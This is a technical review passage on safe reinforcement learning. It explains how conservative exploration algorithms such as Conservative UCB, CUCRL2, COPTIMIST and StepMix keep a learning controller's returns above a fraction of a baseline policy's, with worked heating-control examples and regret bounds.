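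Active selection saves every updated policy and returns the one with the best test result. That policy could be the one retained, and its online test results are better evidence than an offline estimate. But the best result would overstate the policy's value. Suppose 200 policies are all worth 80, and each test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The best result would average about 94. Using 94 as the baseline's value would set a limit that the policy itself could not meet, so the chosen policy needs fresh tests.

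Testing one old policy takes far fewer days than searching among 16. If daily returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, averaging about 96 days of returns estimates the true value to within 2 points with 95% confidence. The test adds no risk if the old policy already runs the building. If the policy has never run the building, the caretakers should be ready to take over.

### What a guarantee inherits from its baseline

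The quality of the old policy matters most when a guarantee is defined relative to it. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) improves on a given baseline only where its model of the environment is accurate. Elsewhere, like baseline bootstrapping, it copies the baseline, including its mistakes.

Laroche and colleagues made baseline quality an explicit setting in their experiments on random tasks. They set the baseline's return to

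η · (best return) + (1 − η) · (random policy's return),

with η between 0.1 and 0.9. If the best policy earns 100 and a random one 0, a baseline with η = 0.9 earns 90, and one with η = 0.1 earns 10. A promise to keep 90% of the baseline's return then means at least 81 in one case and 9 in the other. The algorithm and its proof can be identical.

Laroche and colleagues' poor baselines were also unusually helpful to learn from. They started from the optimal action values, made the choices more random, and then moved probability from the best action to others in random states until the return was low enough. Such a baseline makes scattered mistakes and tries many actions, so its logs include alternatives that a new policy can learn from. A real controller may instead make the same mistake every night, and its logs would then contain no alternative to that mistake.

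A frozen copy of the old policy is therefore a useful reference when live returns show that the policy performs acceptably and the environment has not changed since. Keeping that copy frozen is worthwhile even if another copy continues learning, because a guide that updates itself, as in Automatic Jump Start, no longer shows how well the original policy performed. If the old policy performs badly, it may still be worth keeping for the actions it proposes or the states it reaches, but the operator should take the baseline from another source, such as the caretakers' average. Reserving time for a bad policy, or restricting the learner to its actions, delays improvement when there is no good performance to protect.

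A relative limit can offer little protection when the old policy performs poorly. The best offline-trained policy for the robot hand succeeded in about 1% of its attempts, so a learner that had to keep 90% of that return could fail 99 times in 100 and stay within the limit.

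## Exploring only on credit earned by the baseline

Once live tests have shown that the old policy, or baseline, performs acceptably, an operator can build the limit on early losses into the learning algorithm. In conservative exploration, the new policy acts only if, by a cautious estimate, the learner's total reward will stay above a set share of what the baseline would have earned. Otherwise the baseline acts, and its returns build up credit for later experiments. Proofs for the main algorithms cover every episode of learning but apply mostly to small problems.

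### A company that can afford to lose 10%

The idea began with bandit problems, where each choice earns a reward but does not affect the next choice. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website's landing page. It can never afford to have lost more than 10% of the revenue the current page would have brought in by then. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most at the beginning, when it has the least data, and could break this limit within days.

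This is the cumulative limit applied to single choices instead of episodes. After every round, the learner's expected reward must average at least (1 − α)μ₀ over the rounds so far, where μ₀ is the expected reward of the current page. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a confidence interval for the value of each page, which narrows as data on that page accumulates. In each round it picks the page whose interval has the highest upper end, which is either a good page or one with little data. A standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm would show that page. Conservative UCB first adds up the lower ends of the intervals for every page it has shown so far, plus the one it is considering. It shows the new page if this pessimistic total meets the condition, and the current page otherwise.

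The same calculation works for episodes. Suppose the baseline earns 80 per episode and α is 0.1, so the learner needs an average of 72. Each baseline episode then adds 8 points of credit. After m baseline episodes, the learner may try a policy with a pessimistic value of v if

80m + v ≥ 72(m + 1), or m ≥ (72 − v)/8.

| Pessimistic value of the new policy | Baseline episodes needed at α = 0.1 | Baseline episodes needed at α = 0.05 |
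|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 19 |

A cumulative limit therefore allows an episode to fail completely. After nine baseline episodes the learner has 720 points, exactly the minimum for ten episodes, so the tenth can score zero without breaking the limit. The learner can then follow the baseline for nine more episodes and fail again. In the hospital, the limit would allow one day in ten without heat for as long as learning lasts.

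The last row of the table also describes how exploration usually starts. With no data about a new policy, the only safe lower bound is the worst possible return, which is 0 here. The first trial therefore uses up the credit from nine episodes, even if the policy turns out to be excellent. But the learner can get that credit back, because Conservative UCB recalculates the total with its latest confidence intervals. If the learner later finds that the policy's expected return is at least 75, the first trial counts as 75 instead of 0, and the learner can use the difference for further experiments.

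### What caution costs in a bandit

Bandit algorithms are usually measured by their regret, the total expected reward they lose by not always choosing the best option. Wu and colleagues first consider a simple plan that shows the current page until it has earned enough credit to cover all the losses a standard algorithm might later incur. This meets the condition but multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5.

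Conservative UCB starts exploring as soon as it can afford one trial, and goes back to the current page when its credit runs low. With probability at least 1 − δ, it meets the condition in every round, and its regret after n rounds has the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where K is the number of alternatives and L grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The first term is the regret of an unrestricted algorithm of the same type. The second is the price of the limit. It grows so slowly with n that it becomes a negligible part of the total over a long run. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added cost of about K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the condition only has to hold in the final round.

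The result still holds if the current page's value is not known in advance. The learner then compares a pessimistic estimate of its own earnings with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's, which raises one constant in the bound from 6 to 7. If the rewards can change in the least favourable way instead of following a fixed distribution, the added regret in their analysis rises to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

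In simulations with a default option worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB at α = 0.1. A competing algorithm had low regret but broke the limit in early rounds, because it only had to meet the limit at the end. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a compromise that checks the total only at set checkpoints, so the total can fall below the required minimum between them.

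### Why the condition is harder to state for a building

A bad landing page loses money only while visitors see it, but a bad heating decision can also lower the baseline's later returns. Garcelon and colleagues therefore considered several ways to extend the bandit condition to reinforcement learning.

A condition that compares the policies' long-run average rewards would give a controller with an excellent average full credit even for the three days it may take to warm up a cold building.

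No algorithm can guarantee that the rewards it actually receives will stay above a set fraction of the baseline's, although that comparison would be closer to what an operator cares about. Suppose the baseline's daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the learner only runs the baseline. Through luck alone, its first day's return will be below 90% of the return from a separate day under the same baseline about 28% of the time. The operator also never sees that separate day, since only one controller can run the building at a time.

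Averaging over every course that learning could have taken removes the effect of luck, but the learner observes only one of them. It could simulate the others with a model of the building, but Garcelon and colleagues point out that the errors would grow as the simulated history got longer. They instead chose a condition on what the sequence of policies actually used would earn on average, which the learner can estimate from its own data. Since luck still influences which policies the learner chooses, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

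### Planning for the best case and checking the worst

Their first algorithm, CUCRL2, is for systems that run continuously, without resets. It uses the data to build a set of models that very probably includes the true one. It proposes the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable model in the set, then decides whether to use that policy by calculating what it would earn under the least favourable model.

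The calculation has to allow for the state in which each policy takes over. If a policy earns g per step in the long run, its expected total over t steps lies between

t·g − B and t·g + B,

where B measures how much the starting state can matter. In one test task, where a manager orders stock for a small warehouse, the baseline had g = 0.565 and B = 0.651. Over 1,000 steps it would therefore earn 565 points on average, give or take 0.651. The allowance is tiny for one long run, but CUCRL2 subtracts it again at every change of policy. The learner therefore keeps each policy for a whole stretch of steps, and each stretch can be at most one step longer than the previous one.

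For episodes of fixed length, the check is simpler. A second algorithm, CUCB-VI, works backwards from the end of the episode. If a policy takes action a in state s, its pessimistic value at step h is

v_h(s) = r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + average of v_{h+1} over the estimated next states,

where r̂ is the average recorded reward and b a deduction that shrinks as the pair (s,a) collects data. The algorithm adds these values for all exploratory episodes to the known value of the baseline episodes, and compares the total with the required share of the baseline's returns.

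This version has a weakness when episodes are consecutive days in one building, because it compares each episode with what the baseline would earn from that episode's starting state. If the new controller leaves the wards cold at midnight, the baseline's expected return for the next day falls, so the damage lowers the learner's target instead of counting against the learner. The continuous version avoids this by comparing the learner with what the baseline would have earned if it had controlled the building since the first day.

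Garcelon and colleagues assume that the operator knows the baseline's value, because the baseline is usually the policy already in use. A policy just out of offline training has not yet been used, so its value would have to come from live tests or an optimistic estimate. Overestimating this value makes the learner too cautious, while underestimating it sets the minimum too low.

### Safe from the start, but with no useful promise about speed

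CUCRL2's total regret grows with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does without the limit. The number of steps under the baseline can also grow with √T, partly because of the repeated allowances for changing policy. The proof requires that every policy eventually visits every state, and its bound depends on the longest time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, which can be very long. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets can avoid this. With fixed episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only with the square of a logarithm.

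These bounds involve very large constants. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCB-VI for about 3,000 episodes on a three-by-four grid, with ten steps per episode and α = 0.05. With 12 states and four actions, their bound would allow more than two billion baseline episodes, whatever the baseline earns (calculated here, not in their paper).

In conservative exploration, having too little data doesn't weaken the protection against losses, whereas in baseline bootstrapping it made the guarantee meaningless. When data is scarce, the pessimistic values are low, so the algorithm keeps using the baseline. The limit on losses holds from the first episode, but learning may hardly begin.

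The experiments were more encouraging about speed. In the warehouse task, the learner stayed with the baseline at first, then alternated between the two policies, and finally behaved like the algorithm without the limit. A larger α shortened the first phase. On the grid, the algorithm without the limit broke the condition in 83% of the first 300 episodes. In a maintenance problem with 121 states, where a controller decides when to replace worn components, it broke the condition 53% of the time over the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. The conservative versions never broke the condition in the reported tests, even in the maintenance problem, where α was only 0.001.

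When testing CUCRL2, Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated past policies with the latest data, much as Conservative UCB does. This gives the learner more credit, but their regret proof does not cover the re-evaluation. The baselines were also strong, earning 94% of the best possible average reward in the warehouse test and 92% in the maintenance test.

### Evaluating a policy without a model

Both algorithms need a table of states and actions, so they can't be used for a building with continuous temperatures. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues replaced the model with importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation. It estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to past episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

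Suppose the new policy has a 6% probability of producing a recorded day's valve settings, and the policies used so far had an average probability of 2%. That day's return then gets a weight of three. The weather's probabilities appear in both figures and cancel out, so the learner does not need to model them. The learner also caps the weights, which adds some bias but keeps a few unusual days from dominating the estimate.

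Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, calculates an estimate J(π) and an error margin β(π) for each policy. It proposes the policy with the highest J + β, then checks the cumulative condition using J − β for every policy in its record. If the check fails, the baseline acts.

Daoudi and colleagues proved that COPTIMIST meets the condition after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. At best, its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The proof covers continuous states and actions, which the model-based algorithms cannot handle, but it assumes that the policies' parameters lie within a bounded range and that a small change in them does not change the return abruptly. It also assumes a limit on how much any policy the algorithm might choose can differ from the mix of policies it has already used.

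The overlap assumption is strong. If no earlier policy would ever shut down the boiler, no recorded day contains evidence about a policy that does. In long episodes, even small differences between policies are a problem, because the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old ones to take each recorded action, a day of 144 steps gets a weight of about 1,100, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few such days.

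On the same kind of grid, COPTIMIST never broke the limit but had more regret than the model-based algorithm. Daoudi and colleagues also tested it on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The theory's error margins were too wide to be practical, so they capped the margins at a value chosen for the task. With other caps, the learner needed more than 5,000 iterations to converge. COPTIMIST still stayed within the limit in the reported tests, but the proof does not cover the capped version. The limit was also loose, since it allowed the learner to lose half of what the baseline would have earned.

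### Credit for neural networks

For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues kept the credit rule but replaced the parts backed by proofs with practical substitutes. Any standard algorithm can train the new policy. As in Automatic Jump Start, fitted Q evaluation estimates the policy's return, but here the learner then subtracts a margin for error from the estimate.

They obtain the margin in two ways. One repeats the evaluation on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval, which becomes accurate only as the amount of data grows. The other trains several evaluators on different parts of the data and uses

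pessimistic value = average estimate − λ · standard deviation.

This second version has no proven confidence level, and it fails if the evaluators share an error, as the ensemble of critics did with the expert hopping data. Daoudi and colleagues found that the pessimistic estimates could still be too high, so they replaced α with a smaller number, giving the algorithm a stricter limit than the one it had to meet. For example, an operator who can accept a 20% loss might set the limit to 10%. No theorem determines how much stricter the limit should be.

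They tested the resampling version on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The learner stayed close to the baseline's performance at first and later reached the maximum score. Without the credit rule, the same learner fell far below the limit early on. They tested the ensemble version on simulated running and hopping robots, with five evaluators and α = 0.2. It stayed within the limit most of the time, but avoiding all violations required the stricter setting. The hopping robot needed a smaller λ than the running one because it had to explore more, so the user had to adjust the caution to the task.

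These results come from three runs per method, with baselines taken from halfway through an ordinary training run. Good data from the baseline even helped the learner converge faster. The tests support the approach, but they measure how often the learner broke the limit on a few tasks, whereas the theorems bound the probability that it ever breaks it.

### A minimum for every episode

All the rules so far allow a complete failure after nine good days. The per-episode limit of Li, Huang and colleagues forbids it, because every episode's expected return must reach a minimum γ. In the example, γ is 72, which leaves a tolerance κ of 80 − 72 = 8.

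If a new policy has a pessimistic value of 40, waiting no longer helps. Their algorithm, StepMix, instead lets the new policy act for only part of an episode. Like CUCB-VI, it estimates a model and uses it to plan an optimistic policy. It then builds a series of candidates with different values of h, in which the baseline acts for the first h steps and the optimistic policy acts for the rest. The baseline runs the heating for the whole day at h = 144, and the optimistic policy does at h = 0.

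StepMix calculates a pessimistic value for each candidate and looks for the smallest h that keeps this value at or above γ. Suppose that the candidate with h = 132, which hands over at ten at night, has a pessimistic value of 72.6. With h = 131, which hands over ten minutes earlier, the value is 71.6. The two candidates differ only in who acts at ten to ten, so StepMix leaves that one decision to chance. The new policy makes it with probability

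ρ = (72.6 − 72)/(72.6 − 71.6) = 0.6.

The pessimistic value of the mixture is 0.4 × 72.6 + 0.6 × 71.6 = 72, so the learner departs from the baseline as much as the limit allows. If the baseline's own pessimistic value is below 72, as happens when there is little data, the baseline runs the whole day.

These candidates have the same form as the combined policy in jump-start. But StepMix recalculates the hand-over before every episode, and it compares a pessimistic value with a fixed minimum rather than recent results with the learner's own past. The hand-over can therefore move back to a later step if the latest optimistic policy looks riskier. An operator could add this check to jump-start, but the check needs lower bounds that are valid for the new policy, which an ordinary neural critic does not provide.

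StepMix is more conservative than necessary in one respect. Under the assumptions of the earlier jump-start calculation, handing over the last eight steps can lower the return by at most 8 points. An operator who knows that the baseline scores 80 could allow this before collecting any data. StepMix doesn't require the baseline's value as an input, but it can hand over steps only after collecting enough data to establish that the baseline exceeds the minimum.

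### What an expected return leaves out

Li, Huang and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy before each episode and uses it until the end. Suppose the baseline's pessimistic value is 76 and the optimistic policy's is 40. EpsMix then chooses the optimistic policy with probability (76 − 72)/(76 − 40), or 1 in 9, which makes the average pessimistic value 72. In the experiments, EpsMix learned slightly faster than StepMix.

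However, the guarantee for EpsMix holds only on average over the random draw, so on a day when the draw selects the optimistic policy, the expected return can be well below 72. Even a policy with a pessimistic value of 0 could run for a whole day, with a probability of 1 in 19. Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less conservative in this sense.

StepMix avoids whole days under a policy that fails the check, but its limit also applies to an average, the expected return. A policy that earns 80 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 72, which meets the limit, so the hospital could again lose its heating one day in ten. The stricter rule prevents a learner from saving up credit and then using a policy that is certain to fail. But it doesn't guarantee that a robot learning to walk will never fall, and preventing falls was part of the motivation for a limit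 on every episode. For that, the operator would need a separate limit on the probability of a fall.

### The price of the stricter limit

With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, StepMix's regret has the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ·(1/κ² + S/κ),

ignoring logarithms, where Δ is the gap between the baseline's value and the best possible. The first term matches the best possible rate without any limit, and the others do not grow with K except through logarithms. Two earlier methods for general safety constraints, DOPE and OptPess-LP, also avoid violations, but their regret bounds multiply the main term by 1/κ.

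The added terms stay bounded because the baseline eventually becomes unnecessary. If the true model were known, a candidate that followed the baseline for h steps and then acted optimally would do at least as well as the baseline. So once the estimates are accurate enough, even the candidate with h = 0 passes the check, and the optimistic policy can run whole episodes.

Li, Huang and colleagues compare their result with a lower bound that Yang, Wu and colleagues proved in 2022 for the weaker, cumulative limit. There the extra cost is proportional to

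Δ/[κ(κ + Δ)], compared with Δ/κ² for the main part of StepMix's.

They describe the difference as a small constant factor, but the ratio is 1 + Δ/κ, which depends on the tolerance. If the best policy earns 100, the baseline earns 80 and the minimum is 72, the ratio is 3.5. Raising the minimum to 79 increases the ratio to 21. The stricter limit may therefore reduce reward much more when the baseline is far from optimal and the operator tolerates little loss. Part of the difference may come from the analysis, because the ratio compares an upper bound for one problem with a lower bound for another.

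The experiments used very small random problems, with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Over ten runs per setting, neither StepMix nor EpsMix fell below the required minimum, while an unrestricted algorithm did so early. Raising the minimum delayed learning, and a better baseline improved performance throughout. On an even smaller problem, DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much more regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped following it.

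### If the baseline itself comes from recorded data

StepMix normally starts with a baseline that already exceeds the minimum. Li, Huang and colleagues also analyse the case where the operator has only logs from an unknown policy. In that case, the learner first computes a baseline from the logs with VI-LCB, an offline algorithm that plans with pessimistic values, and then passes that baseline to StepMix.

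The theorem in effect divides the tolerance in two. If the policy behind the logs earns 80 and the minimum is 72, offline learning may lose up to 4 points, and exploration may use the 4 that remain. The number of recorded episodes needed has the order of

H⁵SA/κ̄²,

where κ̄ is half the tolerance, here 4. With that much data, StepMix still keeps every episode's expected return above 72 with high probability, and its regret grows at the same rate as before. The main part of the added cost is 4.8 times as high in this example, because the tolerance for exploration is only half as large and the learned baseline may be slightly worse.

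This result comes closer than the others to a guarantee for offline-to-online learning, since it covers both phases. But the minimum has to be below the return of the policy that produced the logs. As with baseline bootstrapping, the guarantee may therefore allow performance to fall far below that of a good offline-trained controller.

The amount of data required is also large, even for tiny problems. In the experiments, no episode could earn more than 3 points and the minimum was 2.2, so κ̄ could be at most 0.4. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 38,000 recorded episodes. Li, Huang and colleagues used 5,000 and 8,000, and the learned baseline had little effect on the results. Their proof would also work with other offline algorithms that produce a policy close to safe with high probability. The deep offline algorithms in the earlier experiments have no such guarantee.

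### Beyond small tables

Researchers have also studied related safety constraints in models that describe the environment with a limited number of features, which allows more states than a table can hold. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) considers a harder setting, where the objective can change in the least favourable way between episodes and the learner must respect strict limits on costs. Part of its method resembles EpsMix, randomly choosing whether the baseline or an exploratory policy runs each episode. The probability of exploring never falls below a fixed positive level, so the chance of going *n* episodes without exploring shrinks exponentially with *n*.

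That analysis still represents costs as a table of states and actions. None of these works proves a cumulative or per-episode limit for the neural-network learners used in jump-start, policy expansion or imitation bootstrapping. The main missing piece is a lower bound on a new policy's return that stays valid while the network is learning. Without one, the credit rule can allow a policy based on the same overestimates that caused the initial drop.
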